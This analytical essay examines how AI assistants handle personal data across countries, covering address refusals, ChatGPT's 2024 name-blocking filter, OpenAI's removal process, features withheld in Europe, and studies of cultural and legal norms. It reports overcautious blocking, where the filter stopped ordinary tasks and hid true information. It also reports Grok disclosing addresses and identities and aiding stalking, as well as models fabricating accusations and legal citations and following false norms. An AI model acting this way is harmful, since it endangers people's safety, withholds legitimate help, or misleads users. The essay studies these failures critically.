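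OpenAI told Canadian regulators that it trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to withhold home addresses and similar identifiers, even when they were public and the person was well known (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026). It reported success rates of 98% and 100% in its own tests, but gave the regulators nothing to corroborate them. The regulators also found that what OpenAI counted as private or sensitive was narrower than what Canadian law covers as personal information. For example, the company had no way of measuring whether its models disclosed opinions or rumours about someone.

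A request for a home address is probably one of the easier ones for an assistant to refuse, because an address shows exactly where to find a person, and most users with a good reason to contact a stranger can do so another way. Neither Futurism's test nor the one below asked about old criminal convictions, which the public has a stronger claim to know about.

### Refusals that still point to the address

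An assistant can refuse to give an address and then explain where to find it. Justin Sherman, a scholar at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, tested for this in January 2026. In *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), he first asked whether each assistant could provide "someone's home address", without giving a name. Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all refused.

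Sherman's second question to Gemini and ChatGPT was where else he could find one. Gemini named several people-search websites, along with property tax records, voter rolls and court files. ChatGPT described the same kinds of source more generally and with more warnings, but it listed ten data brokers when he asked for names in a third question.

This is weaker evidence than Futurism's test. Sherman named nobody, so the assistants had no address to disclose, and their first refusals don't show what they would have done with a real name. The follow-up answers are more informative, though a search engine would have produced the same list of brokers just as quickly. Sherman accepts that the brokers are to blame for selling addresses, but he complains that a chatbot's simple instructions make it even easier to find someone.

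It's hard to say where an assistant should stop. Someone serving court papers needs to know that property records exist, and so does a person who wants to remove their own address from a broker's website. An assistant that refused to discuss data brokers would keep the second person from protecting themselves. A better rule might be to explain how these sites work but decline to help once a user makes clear that they want to locate a particular private person.

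Gemini's advice also referred to county tax assessors and the US Postal Service, though Sherman had not mentioned a country. Gemini may have inferred the country from his location, or it may treat American records as the default. ChatGPT noted that access to public records varies by country and state. A useful answer for someone in Stockholm would be quite different, because Swedish websites with publishing certificates post people's addresses openly. Sherman's test can't show whether either assistant would give such an answer, or whether ChatGPT would still refuse to repeat an address that any Swede can look up.

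Later reports give little sign that xAI quickly fixed Grok. The company did not respond to Futurism's questions about the address test. In a follow-up the same week, Dupré found that Grok also gave detailed help to a user who asked about stalking. In February 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, Grok reportedly disclosed an adult performer's legal name and birthdate to the public unprompted. She said she had worked to keep both private, and that impersonation accounts appeared afterwards.

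That incident is a single report about a different kind of information, so it can't show how Grok would now answer a request for an address. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 33-name test on a newer version. The people in the original test also seem to have been Americans, so it isn't known whether Grok would disclose the address of someone in Lyon as readily. This matters because the GDPR could give that person a claim that most Americans don't have.

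### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT had a filter that ended conversations involving certain names, whatever the user wanted to know. This was much cruder than refusing to give an address. 404 Media found that ChatGPT stopped responding even when asked to read "David Mayer" from a reversed spelling.

The table lists the six names that users and journalists identified. Its sources are Techdirt's account, Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), and a New York Times report that the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald carried as *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*.

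| Name | Who has the name | Known link to a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | An Australian mayor | Threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been in prison |
| Jonathan Turley | An American law professor | Wrote publicly about an invented harassment allegation, but did not sue |
| Guido Scorza | An Italian data protection expert | Apparently asked for deletion under the GDPR |
| Jonathan Zittrain | An American law professor | None, and he says he made no request |
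| David Faber | An American television journalist | None known |
| David Mayer | Many people | None known, and OpenAI called the block a mistake |

Hood's name was probably the first on the list. He gave OpenAI 28 days to deal with the false claim, and in April 2023 the company agreed to filter it out. Ars Technica encountered the block on his name a few months later. But legal threats don't explain the whole list, since Mark Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation, was not on it when Ars Technica checked.

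OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection, and it lifted that block in early December 2024. It would not comment on the other names, except to say that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. One David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023, had spent his last years dealing with frozen payments and disrupted travel because a Chechen rebel on a watch list had used the same name. OpenAI would not tell the New York Times whether his case was related to the filter.

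Some of the people on the list did not want this kind of protection. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, complains that for more than a year, people who tried to research him with ChatGPT got an error message. He told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. ChatGPT had first invented an accusation against him and then stopped mentioning him at all, which kept it from repeating the accusation but also from describing his work. The block was also bad for Hood, because users who asked about him could no longer learn that he had exposed the corruption.

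The filter also created new problems. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer, whose request for help sorting a class list ChatGPT would refuse. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that hiding the name in faint lettering in an image could stop ChatGPT from working on that image. A website owner could have used the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading the site's pages.

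### Whether a complaint in one country changed answers elsewhere

The blocks applied outside the countries where people had complained. Hood complained from Australia and Scorza apparently from Italy, but journalists at the American publication Ars Technica could not get ChatGPT to write either name. In Britain, The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still triggered errors after OpenAI had fixed "David Mayer". Nobody seems to have checked the list country by country, so there may have been exceptions. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI meant the blocks to apply worldwide or just found one list easier to maintain.

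A worldwide remedy made sense for the false claim about Hood, as it would for the invented murders in the Norwegian case. But the block also hid all the true information about Hood wherever it applied.

OpenAI says it has since made its methods more precise. It told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators that it first considers whether it can correct a false statement. If it can't, it may add the person's name or other verified details to a blocklist. One filter then checks users' prompts for those details, and another checks ChatGPT's answers. For public figures, OpenAI can now block a single detail and leave the rest. It can also prompt the model to search the web for current information when someone asks about a person who has requested a correction.

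These changes would have helped Hood and Turley. They do less for people with common names. OpenAI acts only when it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person making the request, so someone called Maria Garcia may not be able to get a false accusation blocked. This caution is understandable after the David Mayer episode. OpenAI gave the regulators no figures on how often it can match information to a requester.

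Anyone can ask for a removal, with or without an account, according to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. The company weighs factors such as the person's public role, the information's accuracy and age, and the harm it could do. For criminal convictions, it considers how much time has passed and whether the public still has an interest in knowing. The private person in the conviction case would have a good chance of getting the story removed under these factors, but would first have to discover that ChatGPT was repeating it and provide links to the conversations.

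OpenAI states no regional limit on its removals, whereas a successful request to Google under European law normally changes results only for users in the EU. If ChatGPT's removals reach as far as its name blocks did in 2024, the woman in Lyon could stop ChatGPT from telling her ex-partner in Texas about her conviction. The woman in Houston might fail with an identical request, because OpenAI offers removal "under some privacy laws" and judges each request by the laws that apply. In practice this would be localization by data subject, which is much easier here than usual because the person makes the request herself and provides proof of identity.

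In the Canadian investigation, Quebec's regulator similarly reasoned that an invasion of privacy happens where the affected person lives, and that this was enough to bring OpenAI under Quebec's law.

Another promise to the Canadian regulators could affect people outside Canada. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) records that OpenAI agreed in May 2026 to test a new protection for public figures' young relatives within six months. Its models would refuse to give the names or birthdates of children who are not public figures themselves, even when the information is online. If OpenAI trains this refusal into its models, it will probably apply to users everywhere, so the Canadian agreement would also protect a politician's child in Nairobi.

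### Features withheld in Europe

A company can also avoid a privacy problem by not offering the feature that causes it. OpenAI has done this repeatedly in Europe. The table shows four launches, with the terms the company announced at the time.

| Feature | Launch | Where OpenAI withheld it | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory that draws on all of a user's past chats | April 2025 | EEA, Switzerland and the UK | More outside reviews under local rules |
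| Searching connected accounts, such as Gmail, for individual subscribers | June 2025 | EEA, Switzerland and the UK | None specific |
| ChatGPT agent, which uses websites and software for the user | July 2025 | EEA and Switzerland | None specific |
| ChatGPT Health, which can connect to medical records and fitness apps | January 2026 | EEA, Switzerland and the UK | None specific |

Some of these delays were short. The new memory feature reached Europe by June 2025. Free users there had to turn it on themselves, whereas it came on automatically for free users elsewhere who already used memory. OpenAI opened the agent to the EEA and Switzerland later in 2025. When it launched ChatGPT Health, it gave no date for a European release.

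Privacy law probably explains some of this pattern but not all of it. Three of the features handle either the kind of data the GDPR protects most carefully or the messages of people who never gave consent. But the UK got the agent at launch even though its data protection law is still very close to the GDPR, while Switzerland, which is outside the EU, did not. Account search was available to business customers in Europe while individual subscribers had to wait, perhaps because a business takes on some of the legal responsibility for its employees' data. Staffing, commercial priorities and the EU's other technology laws may also have played a part, and OpenAI has not said how much each factor mattered.

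The reason a company gives for keeping an assistant out of a region may not be what decided the matter. In June 2024 Meta said it could not launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe because the product would be second-rate without training on Europeans' posts. In March 2025 it launched a text-only version there, using a model that it said had not been trained on EU users' data. Meta blamed the delay on Europe's complex regulation, but it had an interest in making European regulators look responsible.

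Withholding a feature in some places is a form of localization that depends on where the user is. This works fairly well for memory and health tools, where the person most at risk is usually the user. It works badly for a tool that reads email. If OpenAI withholds the tool in Ireland, it protects everyone who writes to users there, including people in Texas, but it doesn't protect a woman in Dublin who writes to her brother in Texas about her divorce.

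The harm falls on users and can be serious. Someone with a chronic illness may have years of test results from several clinics, and a tool that organizes those results could help them ask their doctor better questions. A person caring for an elderly parent may want an assistant to find the next appointment in a crowded inbox. These users may also have been willing to accept the risk to their own data.

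Withholding a feature can leave people with less privacy. OpenAI promised to keep conversations in ChatGPT Health separate from other chats and not to use them to train its main models. A patient in Madrid who couldn't get the tool could still paste blood test results into an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, where those safeguards don't apply and OpenAI may use the results for training.

For memory and health tools, a protective default seems better than a long delay. OpenAI's European launch of the new memory came close to this, since free users had to opt in. Opting in does much less to protect the sister in Dublin, because her brother can agree only for himself. The case for delay is stronger for a tool that reads other people's messages, but only if the company uses the time to limit what the tool can store, repeat or pass on.

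## How far privacy norms differ between countries, and whether models know it

Local privacy norms are worth following only if people in different countries judge the same disclosure differently. A company can rely on its model to adjust to those differences only if the model has learned them. Surveys provide some evidence about whether people's judgments differ. Experiments on models mostly test social norms in general, such as table manners, so they provide only indirect evidence about privacy norms.

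### Asking people about information flows

Researchers often study privacy norms with vignettes, short descriptions of a single information flow. Each participant rates several, and a computer varies the details at random. In a vignette based on the conviction case, an assistant might tell a landlord or a historian about a theft from five or fifteen years ago, committed by a private person or a mayor. Because the details vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one changes the ratings. They learn more this way than by asking people whether privacy matters, since nearly everyone says it does.

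Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, used vignettes to study the sharing of chatbot conversations. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and showed each of them 30 vignettes in which an organisation received the participant's own conversations. Seven details varied:

- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company
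- the recipient's location (the United States, the European Union or China)
- the purpose
- the topic of the conversations
- whether anyone had asked for the user's consent, or at least informed the user
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether they still contained identifying details

Participants disliked most of what they read. On scales from 0 to 100, the average rating was 38 for appropriateness and 67 for concern. Only consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details had a statistically significant effect on either rating. Sharing conversations without informing the user lowered appropriateness by about four points compared with asking for consent first, and leaving in identifying details lowered it by two. These effects are small relative to the ratings' standard deviation of 31 points.

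The recipient's location had no detectable effect. The ratings of concern are better evidence here than the ratings of appropriateness, because the published appropriateness figures for location seem to repeat those for two of the recipients, probably by mistake. Concern was less than one point higher when the data was sent to China than when it stayed in the United States, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

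Americans have cared more about borders when researchers asked about them directly. *Beyond Our Borders?* describes a 2015 survey in which 71% of American adults would let university researchers in the United States use their biological samples and information, but only 39% would let those in other countries do so. A direct question draws more attention to the border than a vignette that mixes it with six other details. People may also feel differently about biological samples than about chat logs.

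The recipient made no difference in the chatbot survey, but this may not count against Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Every vignette involved giving an organisation a collection of the user's own conversations, and participants may have objected to the whole practice. Their answers don't show how they would judge an assistant that tells a landlord about a stranger. A survey of one country also can't show how norms differ between countries.

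### Differences between countries and within them

In *Apps Against the Spread*, Utz, Becker and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of Germany, the United States and China between June and August 2020. Each participant rated ten imaginary coronavirus apps, which varied in details such as their purpose, what data they collected, who received it and how long they kept it.

| | Germany | United States | China |
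|---|---|---|---|
| Average willingness to use an app (out of 7) | 3.25 | 3.12 | 5.27 |
| Standard deviation | 2.04 | 2.10 | 1.55 |
| Likely to use a contact-tracing app | 37% | 32% | 80% |
| Likely to use a quarantine-enforcement app | 27% | 25% | 72% |
| Average concern about data collection (out of 7) | 5.68 | 5.64 | 5.32 |

Chinese participants were far more willing to use the apps but were only slightly less concerned about data collection in general. They also preferred apps that collected personalised data, whereas Germans and Americans preferred anonymity. German participants were less willing to use an app if it sent their data to private companies, the police or the public.

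The averages and standard deviations give a variance of about 0.97 between the three countries' averages and an average variance of about 3.65 within a country. So differences between countries account for 0.97 / (0.97 + 3.65), or about 21%, of the total variation in the ratings. The other 79% comes from differences between the apps as well as disagreement between people, so it overstates how much people in one country disagree.

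Without China, the share falls to about 0.1%. German and American data protection laws differ greatly, but on average Germans and Americans were almost equally willing to use these apps. A company that inferred people's attitudes from these laws would have expected a much larger gap.

Factors other than privacy norms could also explain the Chinese result. Many Chinese cities already required people to show a health code on their phones, and the Chinese participants trusted their government more than the other participants did. The Chinese sample represented only adults who use the internet. Someone may also accept an intrusive app because they need it to travel, so willingness to install an app is not quite the same as judging an information flow appropriate.

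Attitudes can differ widely under a single law, so an assistant that treated "European norms" as uniform would miss real differences. According to *Willingness to share information for energy efficiency*, 45% of Danes and 41% of Swedes were willing to share personal information securely to improve energy efficiency, but only 25% of Finns and 22% of people in the EU's other countries were. In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a seven-country study of chatbots for emotional support, participants in Britain and the United States had the most positive views of the chatbots' privacy. The Dutch usually had the most negative views, even compared with other Europeans.

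Attempts to rank countries by concern for privacy have given inconsistent results. *Regional Differences in Information Privacy Concerns After the Facebook-Cambridge Analytica Data Scandal* (2022) summarises older surveys that found more concern in individualist countries such as Australia and the United States than in collectivist ones. *A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions?* (2022) mentions an earlier study in which Indians were the least concerned. But in *The role of personal data value, culture and self-construal*, Indian participants valued their personal data more highly than British and American participants. The Indians in that study came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and were unusually familiar with technology, so they may not represent India well. The surveys also measured different things, since valuing personal data highly is not the same as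 worrying about what companies do with it.

Characteristics other than nationality also matter. *People's political views, perceived social norms, and individualism shape their privacy concerns* reports a 2022 survey of 4,260 people in New Zealand, Britain, the United States, Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea about pandemic measures that used individuals' location data. Respondents' politics, individualism and sense of what others expected all helped to explain their concern. A country's average may therefore be a poor guide to the person whose data an assistant is handling.

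These surveys support some localization, especially where a practice is familiar in one country and strange in another, but they give much less support to a single privacy setting for each country. They also mostly measure preferences, which critics of privacy benchmarks distinguish from the norms that apply in a given context. None of them covered old convictions.

### Models' estimates of norms in 90 societies

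Without written local rules, an assistant has to rely on what its model learned about each society in training. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this knowledge in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used a survey, conducted between July 2023 and May 2024, in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 everyday scenarios were on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. Each scenario paired one of 15 behaviours, such as kissing, talking or reading a newspaper, with one of ten situations.

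The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating for each scenario in each society, five times. They then measured how well the models captured the size and pattern of the differences between societies. If three societies rate a behaviour at −1, 0 and +1, a model that estimates −0.5, 0 and +0.5 gets the pattern right but halves the differences. A model that estimates +1, 0 and −1 gets their size right but reverses the pattern.

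| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the survey's | Average correlation with the survey across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

All four models estimated the differences between societies to be less than half as large as the survey found. Their estimates also matched the survey's pattern only weakly. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's estimates rose and fell across societies exactly in line with the survey, and 0 would mean no relationship. Correcting for random error in the survey and the models' answers raised the correlations only slightly, to between 0.26 and 0.40. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-5.

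Within any one society, the models spread their ratings of different scenarios more widely than the survey participants did, so a general reluctance to give extreme numbers does not explain the problem. Eriksson and colleagues also found in earlier research that models estimate everyday American norms more accurately than most human participants do. A model can therefore be very good at predicting what Americans think and still be poor at predicting how Algerians differ from them.

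The models were best at distinguishing societies by their norms on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary conduct such as talking or reading a newspaper. In general, they did better on behaviour that people might call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write about such differences more openly, which would put more of them in the training data. If that is right, privacy norms that people follow without discussing them could be especially hard for a model to learn. For example, the training data might contain much more about families that hide a daughter's boyfriend than about who may ask a neighbour's salary.

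When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were closest to the ones they gave for the United States in three of four cases, and second closest in the fourth. But they were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers, so the models seem to default to their own picture of American views.

Asking in the local language helped a little. In a test of 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it raised the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.12 and reduced the amount by which models understated the differences between societies by 22% to 69%, but some of the added variation was wrong. In a further comparison of four societies, it brought two of the models closer to the survey but not the other two. Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so the researchers could also compare those two countries directly. No model reproduced the difference between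 them, in English or in Arabic.

A serious limitation of the survey is that its samples were not nationally representative and about 70% of the participants were students. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because participants' answers on matters such as belief in God broadly matched those in representative surveys, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its accuracy. The larger problem here is that none of the behaviours named above involves passing on information about someone else.

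### The effect of a country's name and the user's language

A user can reveal a connection to a country by naming it or by writing in its language. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tried to separate these two signals. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, for users from ten countries. Some prompts were in English and others in the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models rated how individualist each piece of advice was.

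In all three models, naming the country affected the advice more than changing the language did. With the country already named, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly less individualist and Gemini's slightly more so, each by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly. These differences are small enough that another set of dilemmas could produce a different result. Still, they give a company little reason to rely on the user's language to bring out local norms.

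Jeripity Venkata also compared the advice with the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. The advice was more individualist than local opinion in most countries, and the gap was largest for Nigeria. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than local opinion, which he attributes to an outdated stereotype of a hierarchical, group-minded society. This comparison needs more caution than the one about language, because it places a model's rating of some advice and a country's average answer about, for example, divorce on the same five-point scale, and a 3 may not mean the same on both.

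Two of the ten dilemmas, one about the stigma of mental illness and one about reporting a family member, are close to questions about disclosure. But the ratings measured individualism, not whether the model's responses supported sharing the information.

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested what models do when a local norm conflicts with someone's personal preference. In the test, PACT, the model chooses between following the custom and allowing the preference. For example, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models chose the custom more often in Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western and Latin American ones, and allowed the preference more often for visitors from distant countries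 than for locals.

The researchers put similar questions to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, asking what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. The country in the scenario again had the strongest influence on their answers. But participants agreed with one another least when the scenario was set in their own country. Borah and colleagues connect this to the familiar psychological finding that people see more variety within their own group than in others. Outsiders may therefore describe a country's norms as firmer than its own people do.

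Models were poor at recognising this disagreement. The researchers measured whether a model's answers varied more on the scenarios that divided people, and the best correlation was only 0.24, from GPT-5.4-mini. This figure does not measure how often models identified the majority's choice, which some did quite well. Telling a model to answer as a person of a given country, age and gender did not consistently help. Most were small models that anyone can download, so leading assistants may do better.

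PACT includes privacy only as one possible motive for an invented preference, but its result on disagreement still matters for privacy. If half the people in a country would tell a landlord about an applicant's old conviction and half would not, an assistant that presents one answer as the national norm misleads both the landlord and the applicant.

### Acting on a norm

A model may pick the right norm from a list but then give advice that doesn't follow it. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, measured this gap with CultureLens, a set of 9,261 scenarios based on published profiles of 75 countries. One scenario involves a wrapped present at a birthday party in Indonesia, where hosts do not open gifts immediately, according to the profile. Three downloadable models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B, either chose between two actions or gave advice in their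 own words, and two other models judged whether the advice fitted the documented norm. The table gives the range across the three models tested.

| Information in the prompt | Chose the documented behaviour | Gave advice that fitted it |
|---|---|---|
| The situation only | 70–78% | 40–52% |
| The country | 76–87% | 58–75% |
| The true norm, without the country | 86–98% | 76–82% |
| The country and the true norm | 93–98% | 93–96% |
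| The country and a false norm | 29–44% | 16–43% |

When given only a country's name, the models chose the documented behaviour in multiple-choice questions much more often than they recommended it when giving advice. A multiple-choice test can therefore make an assistant look better adapted to a country than its users would find it. When given no cultural information, the models gave advice that fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries at least 21 percentage points better than those of the other 70.

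Stating a norm in the prompt worked well when the norm was true and the prompt also named the country. Naming the country helped most when the norm ran against what the model would otherwise have said. Stating a general value, such as the importance of not offending others, helped less. Prompts that stated a value without a country produced fitting advice in 61–75% of cases, no better overall than prompts that named only the country, because a general value doesn't specify what to do.

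The models also followed false norms. When the prompt claimed that Indonesian hosts open gifts at once, the models usually followed the claim, and their advice matched the documented norm less often than when the prompt gave no cultural information. The models still had the correct knowledge. When Arif and colleagues blocked Llama's access to the false statement inside the network, the share of matching answers rose from 18% to 58%, about the same as when the prompt stated no norm.

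Some deference to users' statements about local norms is sensible, since a user in Jakarta may know more about Indonesian birthday parties than a published profile contains. The profiles describe one usual practice for each situation, which the benchmark treats as correct. But the models accepted false statements about as readily as true ones, so their deference was not based on the user's evidence. Training on examples with false norms raised the share of fitting answers to between 85% and 93% when the stated norm was false, and lowered it slightly when the stated norm was true.

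### Tests of privacy norms and privacy law

Researchers have built several tests of whether models respect privacy, but hardly any compare countries. The norms in *PrivacyLens* (2024), a test of AI agents, came from the United States. *PrivacyLens* searched CultureBank, a database of cultural practices, for others but found only 24 usable privacy norms, one of which was that people in the Jewish community keep pregnancies private. *MPCI-Bench* (2026), a newer test that includes images, acknowledges that it does not fully capture how privacy expectations vary between cultures. So nobody yet knows whether models understate differences in privacy norms by half, as they do with everyday behaviour, or by more or less.

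The evidence on privacy law is better. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tested three free models, in both Arabic and English, on the GDPR and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. When asked which article governed a given matter, such as transferring data abroad, the models named the right one 94–100% of the time for the GDPR but only 7–40% of the time for the Saudi law. The language of the question made little difference.

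Across the whole test, the models gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for 91% of the citations they made up. Some of the errors would mislead even a careful reader, because the models often named a real article close to the right one. They made up an article of the Saudi law in six of nine responses to questions about deadlines that appear only in its implementing regulations. Alrajeh collected only about half of the planned answers because of limits on free use, and few came from Gemini. Citing an article is also a narrower skill than applying it. Still, the gap in the models' performance between the two laws is too large to dismiss, and they may well do worse on laws that are discussed online even less than Saudi Arabia's.

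A model can also know several countries' rules but attach them to the wrong countries. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 55 legal issues in China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. The contract may depend on a guardian's approval in China, the minor may be able to cancel it in California, and it may need a legal representative's consent in Germany. The leading models chose the right answer in at least 97% of cases when asked about one named place at a time. But when they had to match three conclusions to the three places, Claude Opus 4.8 got all three right in 87% of cases and GPT-5.6 in 44%.

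These results may exaggerate both the strength and the weakness. Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three other models had agreed, which removed many of the hard ones. Two of those models were earlier versions of GPT and Gemini, so it is odd that their successors failed more than half of the matching questions. The task's format or scoring may explain part of the drop. The test covers contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, but not data protection.

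Giving a model the relevant law does not reliably make it more accurate. In *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can judge if particular information flows are lawful, a simple system that retrieved legal text and added it to the prompt lowered accuracy on GDPR cases. *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (2025) tested models on app code under three privacy laws, including Brazil's and Canada's. Scores were low, and the best model differed from law to law. Both studies used models that are now old, but their results suggest that a company should test an assistant separately on each law it is supposed to follow.

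### Inferred norms and written rules

A company that only tells its model to respect local norms would probably get less localization than it expects. If models treat privacy as they treat everyday behaviour, the model would apply nearly the same norms everywhere, based on its picture of America, with weak and sometimes mistaken adjustments for other places. Even the company would find it hard to check which norms the model was applying.

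Short written rules look more promising, provided they specify a behaviour. "Do not tell a landlord in India which caste a private person belongs to" specifies a behaviour and names the country, the combination that worked best in CultureLens, whereas "Respect Indian attitudes to caste" states a value. A specific rule is also easier for a model to apply than several pages of a statute, and Indian users and regulators could read it and object.

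A model could follow a bad rule just as closely. The landlord could write that everyone in Chennai asks applicants about their community, or the assistant could find the same claim on a website. The company should therefore put its local privacy rules where users cannot override them, and train the model to check what users and web pages say about local customs. CultureLens did not test whether models follow a company's rule when a user's claim contradicts it, so this needs its own experiment.

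Someone also has to find out what the rule should be. A developer's staff in San Francisco could easily write down the same stereotypes that a model picks up from its training data. A vignette survey in the country concerned would be a better start, if it recorded how much people disagree as well as what most of them think. The vignettes should specify that an AI assistant is sharing the information, because people expect different things of AI agents than of other people, and *Cultural Compass* (2026) reports that those expectations vary between cultures. For example, someone might accept a neighbour mentioning an old conviction but object to an assistant telling anyone who asks.

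Running such surveys for every topic in every country would be expensive, and the existing ones suggest it would often be wasted effort. Separate rules for coronavirus apps in Germany and the United States, for example, would have served little purpose. A company could write local rules only for matters where the consequences are serious and the local difference is well documented, such as caste in India, and use its general norms for everything else.

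A written rule can also specify whose country counts. In the audit of personal dilemmas, the models' answers changed most with the country that users named as their own. If models handle privacy the same way, leaving them to infer the norm would in effect mean following the norms of the user's country. Someone in Texas who asks about a person in Chennai has no reason to mention either place, and the model may not recognise the person's name as Indian. A rule based on the data subject's location would at least direct the assistant to consider where that person lives before it answers.
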